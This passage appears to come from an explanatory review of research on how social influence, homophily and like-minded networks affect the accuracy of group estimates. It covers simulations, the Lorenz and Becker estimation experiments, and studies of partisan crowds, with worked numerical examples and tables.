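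Agents then receive evidence from others, one partner at a time. The similarity of two agents is 1 minus the difference between their beliefs, and the chance of choosing a partner is proportional to similarity raised to the power *h*, which ranges from 0 to 10. When *h* is 0, agents choose partners at random. When *h* is 10, an agent whose belief in A is 0.41 is about seven times as likely to choose a partner with the same belief as one whose belief is 0.59.

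The partner shares up to *k* pieces of evidence, the most reliable they hold, divided between A and B according to their own belief. With *k* = 4, a partner who is 75 percent sure of A sends three pieces for A and one for B. The receiver applies Bayes' rule only to pieces they did not already have, so nobody counts the same piece twice.

Suppose ten people each hold one independent signal that is 60 percent reliable, and six signals favor A while four favor B. If they all pool their evidence, everyone reaches a 69 percent belief in A. If the two camps share only among themselves, belief in A rises from 60 to 92 percent among the six and falls from 40 to 16 percent among the four. In the simulation, such splits develop gradually. As the agents who lean towards B grow surer, they choose more similar partners, who send them more evidence for B.

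When agents chose partners at random and shared a lot, they converged on the truth. When they shared little, group beliefs were moderately accurate regardless of homophily. High homophily combined with high sharing produced the least accurate group beliefs and split the population into two opposed camps.

Stein and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings, 70,000 runs in all. They measured each agent's gain as a share of the possible improvement. An agent who goes from 0.4 to 0.7, for instance, has gained half of the possible 0.6. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which show how many standard deviations an outcome changes when a setting rises by one standard deviation. The last column shows how much the effect of one setting changes when the other rises by one standard deviation.

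| Outcome | More sharing per meeting | More homophily | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain of agents who started out right | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Average gain of agents who started out wrong | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| Average gain of everyone | 0.22 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Difference in gain between the two groups | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Inequality of individual gains | −0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

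These figures imply that extra sharing helps agents who started out wrong when homophily is average, makes no difference to them when it is one standard deviation above average, and harms them beyond that. Extra sharing helps agents who started out right until homophily is more than two standard deviations above average. In a separate analysis of individual agents that accounted for their starting beliefs, the unstandardised coefficients were −0.48 for homophily, −0.01 for sharing and −0.12 for the interaction.

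Even in the worst conditions, the population as a whole nearly always benefited somewhat from sharing evidence. The group of ten shows how the average can improve even when a group splits. When the camps separate, the average belief in A rises from 52 to 62 percent, because the six gain more than the four lose. That is better than no communication but worse than the 69 percent they would have reached together, and the four end up more wrong than they started.

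The agents are "perfect" reasoners only in a limited sense. They take each piece of evidence at its stated reliability but ignore that they chose a similar partner and that the partner chose what to send, a kind of error Levy and Razin call selection bias. An agent who knew the rules of the model would suspect that there was more evidence for A elsewhere. The simulation therefore shows that agents can split even if they share honestly and use each piece of evidence correctly, but not that flawless reasoners would split.

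### What simulations can establish

Simulations are good at isolating causes. Hahn's team paired agents with identical shadow agents that saw the same evidence but never communicated, which no experimenter could do with people. Simulations can also show that a particular cause is unnecessary. Agents with no feelings or loyalties can polarise, so a divided public does not by itself prove that people are reasoning in a partisan way.

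Stein and colleagues describe their work as a "computationally aided thought experiment." The coefficients in the table depend on the range of settings they chose and cannot show how large an effect is outside the model. The main pattern held under changes such as larger populations, agents who shared only supporting evidence, and agents who were more likely to reject information from the other group, but it weakened when the initial evidence was better.

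They also argue that if unlimited sharing can harm ideal agents, it is prudent to expect harm among real people. But not all human limitations make things worse. People who ignore most of what they hear in effect share less evidence, which in this model protects groups with high homophily.

The four mechanisms also apply to peer averaging to different degrees. In a homogeneous network, the experimenter assigns partners by party, not belief, so a Republican who knows the right answer still contributes to the average others see. People with the wrong answer cannot form a separate group, as Stein's agents can. They also see a single number and no evidence, so they have little to double-count or criticize.

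People who see their neighbours' average could treat it as further support for a view they already hold and move beyond it. In the estimation experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, however, few people went past it.

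## Experiments on questions without politics

Much of the experimental work on peer averaging uses questions on which political parties take no position, such as the length of a border or the number of pennies in a photograph. Party loyalty cannot explain how people revise their answers to these questions, so researchers can isolate the effect of seeing an average. The two best-known experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other. One team concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, and the other concluded that it can make crowds wiser.

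### Twelve students and six questions

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich and tested them in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated the answer to each of six questions five times in a row. The questions covered the population density of Switzerland, the length of its border with Italy, how many inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006, and how many murders, rapes and assaults the Swiss authorities registered that year.

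In the control condition, participants saw only their own last answer between estimates. In the aggregated condition, they also saw the average of all 12 answers from the previous round. In the full condition, they saw a chart of everyone's answers in every earlier round, with the latest numbers beside it. Each group answered two questions in each condition, giving 24 group results per condition.

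The researchers paid 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10 percent of the truth, 0.70 for one within 20 percent and 0.35 for one within 40 percent. All five rounds counted, and students learned the right answer only after the last, so nobody could earn anything by agreeing with the others. A few students amused themselves by entering absurdly large numbers to see how far the group's average would jump, and the researchers dropped those answers from their analysis.

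### Agreement without accuracy

When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, while answers in the control condition hardly changed. Lorenz and colleagues describe three harms that came with this convergence.

The spread of estimates fell sharply in both conditions where students saw other answers, but the collective error, the squared distance between the group's combined answer and the truth, barely moved. "How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect" calls this loss of diversity without a matching gain in accuracy the social influence effect.

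The range reduction effect concerns people who consult the group from outside. To measure it, the researchers sorted the 12 estimates from lowest to highest. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between the two middle estimates, 5 if it lay outside those two but within the middle four, and so on down to 0 if it lay outside the whole range. Seeing other answers lowered the score by about one point compared with the control condition, and by more when students saw only the average. A minister who asked such a group for advice would get a narrow range of answers, with the truth nearer the edge of that range or outside it.

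The confidence effect is psychological. Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and fifth estimates. Their certainty rose in both information conditions relative to the control condition, although the groups had become barely more accurate.

### The long tail

The collective error fell slightly, mostly among students who saw the average. This happened because the first guesses had a long right tail, which put the ordinary average far above a typical student's guess. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back, gives extreme guesses much less weight.

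| Question | True value | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density (per square km) | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Border with Italy (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Zurich's new inhabitants | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The ordinary mean was too high on all six questions and came closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3 percent of cases. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, came closer in 77.1 percent, so Lorenz and colleagues used it to judge their groups. But they didn't show it to students, because few people would have understood it. Seeing the ordinary mean instead moved most students' estimates up towards the truth, because the typical guess had been too low. The researchers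 warned that other questions might produce a different result.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, calculated how large this drift should be. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ordinary mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. In the Swiss data σ averaged 1.39, so the mean would typically be about 2.6 times the median. Students gave what they saw a weight of about 0.53 on the logarithmic scale, so the typical answer should rise by a factor of 2.6 to the power of 0.53, or about two-thirds.

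At that rate, the median estimate of the number of rapes would rise from 250 to about 420, closer to the true 639. The median estimate of Zurich's new inhabitants would rise from 10,000, which was almost exactly right, to about 16,700. When students saw all 12 guesses instead of the mean, they moved as if towards the geometric mean, and the centre of the group's answers did not shift significantly. The drift comes from showing students the mean, which matters for any experiment that shows people their peers' average.

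### Better individuals and a narrower crowd

Farrell (2011) pointed out in a short letter, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that the students' individual estimates had improved, and so had their pay. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut and the rest of the original team (2011) accepted this as a consequence of the diversity prediction theorem, since the spread of estimates had shrunk while the group's error had barely changed. They called the result "collective tunnel vision" because an outsider could mistake the experts' narrow, confident answers for independent agreement.

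The two sides disagree about whether individual or group accuracy matters. A student who wants to know how long the border is should look at other people's answers, but a pollster who wants the group's best estimate should collect the answers before people see one another's.

Madirolas and de Polavieja also found a link in the Swiss data between being accurate and sticking to one's answer. On the border question, where the true length was 734 km, they calculated a geometric mean of 302 km for the whole crowd and 714 km for the students who changed their answers least after seeing others'. The second figure probably overstates how well the method works, because they chose the subgroup by looking for cut-offs at which its answer differed significantly from the crowd's. Still, the stubborn students gave higher answers on a question where most people guessed too low.

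Stated confidence was a much poorer guide to accuracy. Madirolas and de Polavieja got no improvement from selecting students who said they were sure. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 52 people 32 general-knowledge questions and found almost no correlation between confidence and error (−0.03). Only the highest confidence rating was very informative, since about 80 percent of those answers were good or very good. High confidence became less informative after people had seen someone else's estimate.

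### Networks of forty

The experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola was almost ten times as large. They recruited 1,360 people online and put 1,040 of them into networks of 40. In the 13 decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours and saw the average of their answers. The 13 centralised networks were stars, with one randomly chosen person connected to each of the other 39. The remaining 320 people formed control groups. Participants did not know which kind of network they were in.

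Some networks estimated quantities, such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. The distribution of guesses for such questions reliably has a long right tail. Other networks estimated percentages, such as the share of people in a crowd who were wearing hats. Some of these groups estimated the share who were *not* wearing hats, so that the distributions of guesses would vary widely in shape.

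The researchers measured errors in standard deviations of the first guesses, so that they could pool the questions.

| Condition | Error of group mean, first answer | Error of group mean, third answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 | not significant |
| Decentralised | 0.69 | 0.62 | −10% |
| Centralised, central person on the helpful side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 | −43% |
| Centralised, central person on the harmful side of the mean | 0.84 | 1.01 | +19% |

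In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent, as expected if social influence reduces diversity. But the group mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks, the error of the median fell by 12 percent, and the average individual error fell by 23 percent. Individual error fell by only 3 percent in the control groups, so revising estimates without social influence explains little of the improvement.

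The group mean improved because accurate people revised less. Across everyone in a network, the revision coefficient was 0.25, and the decentralised networks improved most on the questions where it was highest (the correlation between the coefficient and the change in error was −0.71). Accurate people were not general experts, since accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 for quantities and 0.03 for percentages). People seem to have kept particular answers that they had reason to trust.

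That also makes it hard to choose a good central person in advance. In the centralised networks, the central person pulled the group in the right direction on 30 of 57 questions and in the wrong direction on the other 27, and the group mean did not reliably improve overall. The central people's own average error did fall, from 0.98 to 0.78, because they were the only ones who heard from everybody.

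Becker and his co-authors think that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect a group improvement, and they support this with simulations based on its data. That is plausible, but the kind of question probably matters too. In the trial-by-trial figures in the Becker appendix, the error of the mean fell by about 0.10 standard deviations on percentage questions and by only about 0.035 on quantity questions, the kind Lorenz asked. Part of that difference may come from the scale, because wild guesses inflate the standard deviation on quantity questions. Even the larger figure is modest, and about nine-tenths of the average group's original error remained after two rounds.

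### Loud voices and wild guesses

Almaatouq, Rahimian, Burton and Alhajri, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that the conflict goes away once researchers take into account both who has influence and what the first guesses look like. In their model, a group's final answer is a mixture:

final answer = *ω* × one person's estimate + (1 − *ω*) × average of everyone's estimates

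If *ω* is 0, everyone counts equally, and if it is 1, one person decides. The model picks that person at random, and the authors calculate how often giving that person more weight brings the answer closer to the truth.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000. Their average is 1,090. With *ω* at one-third, there is a nine in ten chance that the most influential person guessed 100, and the final answer drops to 760. If that person guessed 10,000, it rises to 4,060. Centralisation improves the answer nine times out of ten, but the average error is 990 with or without it. The authors acknowledge that their results depend on this scoring method, which counts how often centralisation does better and ignores by how much.

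When guesses have a long right tail, most people are below the mean, so giving extra influence to a person picked at random usually lowers the group's answer. That helps a group whose mean is too high and hurts one whose mean is too low. In simulations with 50 people and *ω* at one-third, centralisation improved the odds when the group overestimated or its guesses were very scattered, and worsened them when it underestimated and its guesses were close together.

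To test this, the authors reanalysed 687 group answers from four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker. For each question they calculated a number, *R*, between 0 and 1. A high *R* means that a skewed curve fits the first guesses better than a bell curve does. The higher *R* was, the more likely a group was to improve after its members saw or heard each other's estimates. Groups had larger errors with social influence than without it when *R* was below about 0.5, and smaller errors when *R* was above that.

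This accounts for a good deal of the disagreement, but it is limited evidence about networks because the regression had no direct measure of centralisation. It treated every group whose members interacted as centralised, on the grounds that some people are always more talkative or more stubborn than others, and every group without interaction as decentralised. Becker's networks with equal ties therefore counted as centralised. The reanalysis supports the claim that skewed guesses make social influence more useful, while the claim about the shape of the network rests more on the mathematics.

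The choice of average also matters. The reanalysis scored groups by their ordinary average, while Lorenz used the geometric mean. A crowd whose ordinary average starts out 1,300 percent too high can improve a lot if its wildest guessers move towards the rest. The same crowd's geometric mean has much less room to improve, because it gives those guesses less weight from the start.

### Yes-or-no questions

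Averaging works differently when there are only two possible answers. In 2025, Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, modelled a person who partly uses their own judgement and partly follows the crowd:

chance of answering correctly = (1 − *w*) × *I* + *w* × *S*(*x*)

Here *I* is the chance that someone working alone gets the question right, *x* is the share of the group that is currently right, and *w* is the weight of social influence. The S-shaped curve *S*(*x*) = *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²) describes people who follow the majority more than proportionally. If 30 percent of the group are right, someone who only copied others would be right about 16 percent of the time.

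Suppose 30 percent of people get a question right alone and *w* is 0.5. If everyone answers at once and then repeatedly revises, the share with the right answer falls to 23 percent and then settles at about 17. A mistaken majority grows on a yes-or-no question, whereas averaging numbers with equal social weights would leave the group mean unchanged. This fits a 2022 experiment that Yang and Grenier reanalysed, in which groups improved if more than half of their members started out right and got worse if fewer than half did.

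The order of speaking can reverse this. If people answer one after another, whoever goes first has disproportionate influence, so identical groups can end up mostly right or mostly wrong. On easy questions, an early mistake can lead most of a group to the wrong answer when the majority would otherwise have been right. An early correct answer can occasionally produce a correct majority on questions that most people get wrong, even though individuals do worse on average.

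Yang and Grenier looked for this split in four earlier experiments. In the three where people answered in turn, groups clustered around two different outcomes. Groups did not do so in the fourth, where everybody answered simultaneously, and Yang and Grenier attribute this to its having only two rounds of revision. They set the strength of influence separately for laboratory, online and simultaneous experiments, so the model's match to the data shows that it can reproduce all of these results but is weaker evidence that it would have predicted them.

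### Errors that everyone sees

Most of these experiments pass on people's estimates unchanged, but Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) altered them in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. They put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, but the researchers told them it might not be. The true value was between 50 and 250 on a scale with no unit, and most people began by guessing too low because many of these numbers sound too high for a room.

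From the second round on, participants also saw the other three people's previous estimates. One set of groups saw them unaltered. In another, the software added a separate random error of up to 5 units for each reader, as if each had misread the message. In a third, it added the error before posting the estimate, so several readers could see the same wrong number.

Errors of the same size did more harm when they were made at the source than when each reader misread the message separately. With separate misreadings, a round contains 12 independent errors, one for each reader of each message, and they largely cancel out. With errors at the source, there are only four, each reaching three readers, so they add three times as much variance to the group as a whole. Groups with errors at the source spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong value. Separate misreadings sometimes left groups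 better at correcting themselves than accurate messages did, apparently because they weakened agreement on a wrong value. People did not follow their peers any more strongly when the errors were at the source, but they were following the same mistakes.

### Groups whose errors share a direction

The model in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026), like Eger's, does not assume that people are right on average. The group's shared bias then depends on how readily each person gives way to others, and the authors consider it more feasible to change this susceptibility than to change who hears whom.

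An improvement of 10 percent, as in Becker's experiment, would lower the Republicans' mean estimate of the rise in unemployment only from 1.7 points to about 1.58, when the true figure was 0.5. If their guesses originally ran from 0.5 to 3.0 and the spread shrank by 43 percent around the new mean, the range would then be roughly 0.9 to 2.3. The group mean would be closer to the truth, but no member would still hold the right answer, so both teams could claim that their prediction had come true.

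Members would probably also become more confident. When participants in Moussaïd's experiment saw an estimate within about 30 percent of their own, they tended to keep their answer and become more confident in it. They changed their minds most when the other estimate was moderately far from theirs. In a group with a shared error, most people will see estimates close to their own, and the few who are right will see the most disagreement.

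The direction in which the group moves depends on whether those few hold their ground. In Becker's experiment they did so slightly more often than others, but no participant had a reason to favor a higher count of sweets in the jar. On a political question, the people furthest from the truth may be the most committed to their side and the least willing to revise their estimates. The revision coefficient would then be negative, and averaging would amplify the error.

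## Experiments on partisan questions in like-minded groups

People may have a reason to prefer one wrong answer to another on a political question. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested whether groups drawn from a single party can still correct their errors. Becker and Centola had already run the experiments in which networks of forty people estimated calories and sweets.

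The experiments tested the worry that the most biased people revise their beliefs least, since partisan bias is associated with more extreme beliefs and may also make people respond less to what others think.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 10. Four Republicans estimate 10, 12, 16 and 22, and four Democrats estimate 10, 8, 4 and 2. The group means are 15 and 6, so the partisan gap is 9. Everyone then sees their own party's mean, without hearing any arguments, and revises their estimate. If the person furthest from the truth in each party has a social weight of 0.2, and the others have weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as their answers get closer to the truth, the Republican mean rises to 16, the Democratic mean falls to 5.3, and the gap widens to 10.7.

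Theory alone cannot settle whether the biased or the accurate people are more stubborn when they answer questions about their own party's record.

### The two experiments

The team preregistered its design and predictions before collecting the data, so it could not pick a flattering test afterwards. Each network contained 35 people from one party, and each person had four neighbours. Participants gave three answers to each question, as in Becker's earlier experiments, and control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

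Sloat's *Polarizing Echo Chambers Had an Unexpected Effect on Political Misinformation* reports that the two experiments included 2,240 people, enough for 64 groups of 35. Because members of a network influence one another, statistical tests should count each network as one observation, so the evidence comes from a few dozen groups rather than two thousand independent people.

Everyone in the experiments had the same number of listeners, so if the mean moves in the same direction in network after network, some kinds of people must be moving further toward their neighbours' answers than others. Participants revised only twice, so a final answer could reflect at most 17 of the 35 first answers: the person's own, those of four neighbours, and those of up to 12 neighbours of neighbours. The experiments therefore show the beginning of the averaging process, before the group is close to full agreement.

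The team chose factual questions known to elicit partisan bias. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, gives as examples how much unemployment changed during Barack Obama's administration and how much the number of undocumented immigrants had changed in ten years. Sloat's example is the unemployment rate at the end of Obama's time in office.

The second experiment added partisan priming, which reminds participants of their party loyalties. The first experiment had no such reminder, so a sceptic could argue that its participants had treated the questions as a quiz and ignored their politics.

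### What happened to the estimates

Becker, Porter and Centola found that social influence made beliefs more accurate and the parties less polarised. The result has four parts.

The group mean moved towards the truth in both parties, so the groups corrected themselves instead of amplifying their bias. This result is the most directly relevant to the fear of echo chambers.

Individual beliefs also became 35 percent more accurate after people exchanged information, according to Penn Today. Simply rethinking their answers probably explains little of this improvement, since it barely helped the control groups in the earlier experiment on sweets and calories.

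The 35 percent figure measures the improvement in individuals' answers, not in the group's mean. In Pilgrim and Becker's reanalysis of six experiments, which included the partisan data, the variance of estimates fell by about 64 percent on average in the trials where it fell. If that happened in a group whose mean was wrong by one standard deviation and never moved, the average squared error of its members would drop by 32 percent, simply because their estimates had moved closer to the same wrong mean. If the mean were wrong by two standard deviations, the error would drop by 13 percent. Penn Today does not say whether its figure refers to squared or absolute error, but a large gain for individuals is clearly compatible with entrenchment. The movement of the group mean rules out entrenchment.

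The third part is dispersion, which shrank as people became more similar to members of their own party. The fourth is the distance between the parties. People also became more similar to members of the other party, whose answers they never saw.

That last finding could arise because the parties' average answers moved closer together, or merely because answers within each party became less spread out. If two Republicans answer 2 and 8 and two Democrats answer 0 and 6, the party means are 5 and 3, and the average distance between a Republican and a Democrat is 4. If everyone then moves halfway to their own party's mean, that distance falls to 2.5, but the gap between the party means is still 2. In the partisan experiments, however, the party means also moved closer together, which the narrower spread within each party cannot explain.

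### How groups that never meet can converge

Becker, Porter and Centola stress that polarisation fell even though members of the two parties had no ties to each other in the experiments. The simplest explanation is that both parties were moving towards the right answer, and therefore towards each other. Each party contains some people who roughly know that answer, and if they stick to it, the rest of their group moves towards it.

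The table compares one round of averaging among the eight people from the earlier example under different assumptions about who is stubborn. In every case the social weights are between 0.2 and 0.8 and average 0.5.

| | Start | Everyone equally stubborn | Most biased stubborn | Most accurate stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican mean (truth is 10) | 15 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Democratic mean (truth is 10) | 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
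| Partisan gap | 9 | 9 | 10.7 | 7.3 |

If both parties remove the same share of their error, the gap between them shrinks by that share, whether they err on the same side of the truth or on opposite sides. On the Obama unemployment question, where the true rise was 0.5 points, if each party removed 10 percent of its error, the means would move from 1.7 and 0.7 to 1.58 and 0.68, and the gap would fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

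The parties can also become more accurate and more divided at the same time. If the Democrats in that example removed all of their error and the Republicans removed only 5 percent of theirs, the means would be 0.5 and 1.64, and the gap would grow to 1.14. Becker and his co-authors therefore had to measure accuracy and the gap between the parties separately.

The gap between the parties could also shrink without any learning. On a percentage question, for example, people who answer 50 because they have no idea might ignore their peers out of indifference, and both parties would then drift towards 50 whatever the truth. This objection does not apply to the partisan experiments, because accuracy improved along with agreement.

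### How much comes from outliers

A few wild guesses can produce much of this pattern. Suppose 34 Republicans in a network answer 14, one answers 100, and the truth is 10. The group mean is about 16.5. The person who answered 100 sees that their neighbours' average is 14 and moves 30 percent of the way towards it, to 74.2. If the four neighbours who see the 100 also move 30 percent of the way towards the average they see, their increases offset that decrease and the group mean doesn't change. But if they ignore the 100 and stay at 14, the group mean falls to about 15.7.

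The group's error has then fallen by 11 percent, about as much as in the decentralised networks of the earlier experiment on sweets and calories. Yet 34 of the 35 people have not changed their minds, and their shared lean of 4 remains. The same effect could narrow the partisan gap if each party's most extreme guesses favoured its own side.

Granovskiy et al. (2015) found that outliers behaved this way on trivia questions with answers between 0 and 100 percent, such as the share of Americans who are left-handed. People whose answers were far from the correct one moved towards the group mean. Their answers tended to be nearer to 50 than other members' answers, so the whole group shifted away from 50. Social information improved the groups' performance slightly but significantly. A scale that stops at 100 limits how far off a guess can be, so moving outliers towards the mean cannot help much.

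The median is a good check on whether an improvement comes only from outliers, because one person's wild guess hardly affects it. In the earlier experiment on sweets and calories, the median improved about as much as the mean, so outliers did not explain all of the improvement. For partisan questions, the most informative measure would be the gap between the two parties' medians, because it shrinks only when people near each party's median change their answers.

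Moving outliers toward the group average still helps them, and they are often the most misinformed members of their party. But it achieves less than correcting a belief that most of the party shares.

### Motivation to be accurate

Becker points out in Penn Today's account that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that this is an important factor in how people process social information. He says more research is needed on groups that would rather stir up controversy.

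Motivation can affect the results in two ways. Bullock and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers narrows partisan gaps before anyone has seen a peer's answer, so a group that cares about accuracy starts with less error to correct. Motivation may also change how people use their party's average, which those who want the right answer will treat as a clue but those who want to sound loyal may treat as a guide to what loyal people say. The control groups show what participants do without peers, but testing what networks would do without the motivation to be accurate would require networks of people who have nothing to gain from being right.

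People who want to be accurate do not always become more so by seeing their peers' answers. Robbett, Colón and Matthews (2022), in *Partisan Political Beliefs and Social Learning*, asked 1,140 American partisans five true-or-false questions about politics and paid 25 cents for each correct answer. Topics included voter fraud in Georgia in the 2020 election and unemployment under Donald Trump. Some participants saw how five randomly chosen members of their own party had answered. Those who had asked for this information were only 1.2 percentage points more likely to be right than members of their party who had answered alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

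When most of their five peers gave an answer that was both wrong and unfavourable to their own party, participants still followed the majority two-thirds of the time. This looks more like a sincere attempt to learn than like loyalty, since a loyal partisan would have preferred the other answer.

The format of the questions helps to explain why participants learned so little. In a preliminary test, 70.5 percent of Democrats correctly answered the question about Georgia. If five Democrats are drawn at random from such a group, the chance that most of them are right is 84 percent. If only 40 percent of a party knows the answer, that chance falls to 32 percent. Following the majority therefore helps a party that is mostly right and hurts one that is mostly wrong. The answers to three of the five questions favoured Democrats and the other two favoured Republicans, so gains on some questions could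 offset losses on others.

An average of numbers preserves more information than a majority vote. If six Republicans think that unemployment rose by 2 points and four know that it rose by 0.5, the average is 1.4. The better-informed minority lowers the number everybody sees, whereas it would lose a vote between "more than 1 point" and "less than 1 point".

### An average without names or arguments

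The networks in these experiments resemble an echo chamber in that everyone hears only their own side, but in most other respects they are unusually orderly. Participants saw one number, with no names, arguments, jokes or insults. The researchers assigned the neighbours, and nobody could build up a large following or drop a neighbour who gave an unwelcome answer.

Perhaps the most important difference is that everyone had to answer. On a social network, people with strong views may post more often than those who are unsure. Suppose that four Republicans estimate 10, 12, 16 and 22, but only the last two post. Everyone then sees an average of 19 instead of 15. If all four move halfway towards it, their estimates become 14.5, 15.5, 17.5 and 20.5, and the group mean rises from 15 to 17. The group's error grows because the two most accurate people stayed silent, even though all four were equally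 stubborn. If everyone had posted, the mean would have stayed at 15.

Becker told Sloat that the results do not reflect a situation driven by controversy, such as one might expect on social media. He also noted that much political polarisation consists of people disliking each other, and that facts may matter less when tribal feeling takes over. The second experiment primed people by reminding them of their party, but that is a mild treatment compared with having an argument in front of friends.

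His co-authors also described the finding in limited terms. Porter said that echo chambers "need not necessarily" make people less accurate or more polarised, and Centola spoke of "properly designed" social networks. The experiments support these statements well. They refute the claim that like-minded influence always amplifies bias, but they show little about how often it does so outside the laboratory.

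The experiments also compare like-minded groups with people who revise alone, not with mixed groups. Centola told Penn Today that an earlier study by his lab had put Democrats and Republicans in the same networks, and that contact between them could eliminate polarisation on contentious issues such as climate change. Like-minded groups could therefore do better than people who revise alone but worse than mixed groups.

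It is unknown how long the improvement lasts, because participants gave their third estimate at the end of the exercise and the design includes no later test. If people's errors came from the news they follow or the friends they talk to, they would still be exposed to those sources the next day. Someone who lowered an estimate because four strangers gave lower numbers has learned no reason for the new figure, and may have trouble defending or even remembering it.

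### Later evidence

No direct replication with human participants seems to have appeared by late 2026. Chuang and colleagues ran the closest copy, using AI agents instead of people. Other researchers have reanalysed the data or run related experiments with different questions and forms of influence.

Pilgrim and Becker's reanalysis covers three experiments, including the partisan one, in which people saw numerical estimates from their peers. In networks where everyone had the same number of ties, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group mean became less accurate. Pilgrim and Becker also tested whether listening to others makes the best-informed people less accurate. To avoid counting lucky guessers as well informed, they ranked each person by their accuracy on other questions. The most accurate quarter were also likely to improve,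 and about as likely as everyone else.

These results are reassuring for individuals, but they pool partisan questions with neutral ones, so they cannot show whether partisans do worse. Pilgrim and Becker also say they could not measure how much influence each person had, so their reanalysis leaves open whether accurate people were the stubborn ones when the topic was political.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Derreumaux, 2023) provides some support for learning among partisans. When partisans sampled data about gun policies for themselves, their errors fell. In the first study, errors fell further when they also saw the averages of other people's answers. Having evidence as well as peers' answers would make it easier for them to recognise a good correction.

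The clearest contrary result comes from Argentina. Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians*, recruited 180 people who clearly supported either the centre-right party of former president Mauricio Macri or the centre-left party of Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. The participants judged whether 20 statements by politicians were true or false. Ten statements came from each side, and a fact-checking agency had rated five of each side's statements true.

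Participants first judged the statements alone and got about 12 of the 20 right. The researchers then put 60 of them into pairs who supported the same party and 60 into pairs who supported opposing parties. Partners saw each other's answers and had a minute to discuss each statement on which they disagreed. The other 60, the control group, spent the time on unrelated questions. Everyone then judged the statements again. Only people whose partner supported the other party became more accurate than the control group. In a second experiment, 240 people received feedback from supporters of the same party or the opposing one instead of working in pairs. Again, only feedback from supporters of the opposing party improved accuracy.

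Partners can learn from each other only where they disagree. Two people who are each right 60 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will disagree on 48 percent of statements, or about ten of the 20. If members of the same party tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree on fewer. A pair also has a narrower range of opinion than a network of 35, where someone is likely to know the answer. True-or-false judgements don't allow the small changes that can shift an average.

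This is weaker evidence against Becker, Porter and Centola than it first appears. The researchers planned the sample for their first experiment to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a modest gain in like-minded pairs. Also, even if only one kind of pair beats the control group significantly, the two kinds may not differ significantly from each other. The Argentine experiments do show that the benefit of like-minded influence is not large enough to turn up everywhere.

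Bak-Coleman, Tokita and colleagues (2022), in *Collective wisdom in polarized groups*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They wanted to separate limited contact between opposing groups from the groups' tendency to hold opposing views, since the two usually occur together. They simulated agents that behaved as participants from across the political spectrum had behaved in experiments, then checked the results against further experiments.

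They found that the two sides could differ in how they express what they know and in how they respond to what others know. Together with the structure of the network, these differences can make a group wiser or mislead it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that many of the differences are incidental to the topic. On one question, a party's well-informed members may be the ones who speak up and stand firm, while on another its most confident members may be the most mistaken. The questions that Becker, Porter and Centola chose are therefore a sample of possible contexts, and a group that corrects itself on unemployment may not do so on immigration.

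## Experiments with party cues and a choice of whom to consult

In the partisan crowds experiment, people saw the average answer of neighbours the researchers had assigned to them, without names or party labels. Outside the experiment, people usually know whose opinion they are hearing and have often chosen to hear it. A party label might lead someone to dismiss a good answer from the other side, and people who pick their own advisers might never hear from the best-informed people.

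### Forecasting Arctic sea ice

Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) studied party labels in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* by asking participants to forecast how much sea ice would cover the Arctic in 2025, based on a NASA graph. NASA's projection was 4.04 million square kilometres, lower than the last point on the graph. People often miss the downward trend because they give the last point too much weight, which is known as endpoint bias. This is the study of mixed networks that Centola mentioned to Penn Today.

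The team recruited 2,400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half described themselves as conservative and half as liberal. Everyone gave three answers and earned more the closer their answers were to NASA's projection.

Each of the five conditions had 12 groups of 40. In the two control conditions, all-conservative and all-liberal groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The other three conditions used bipartisan networks of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, in which everybody saw the average answer of four neighbours. One condition showed only that average, another added the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties below it, and the third listed the neighbours' usernames and political ideologies.

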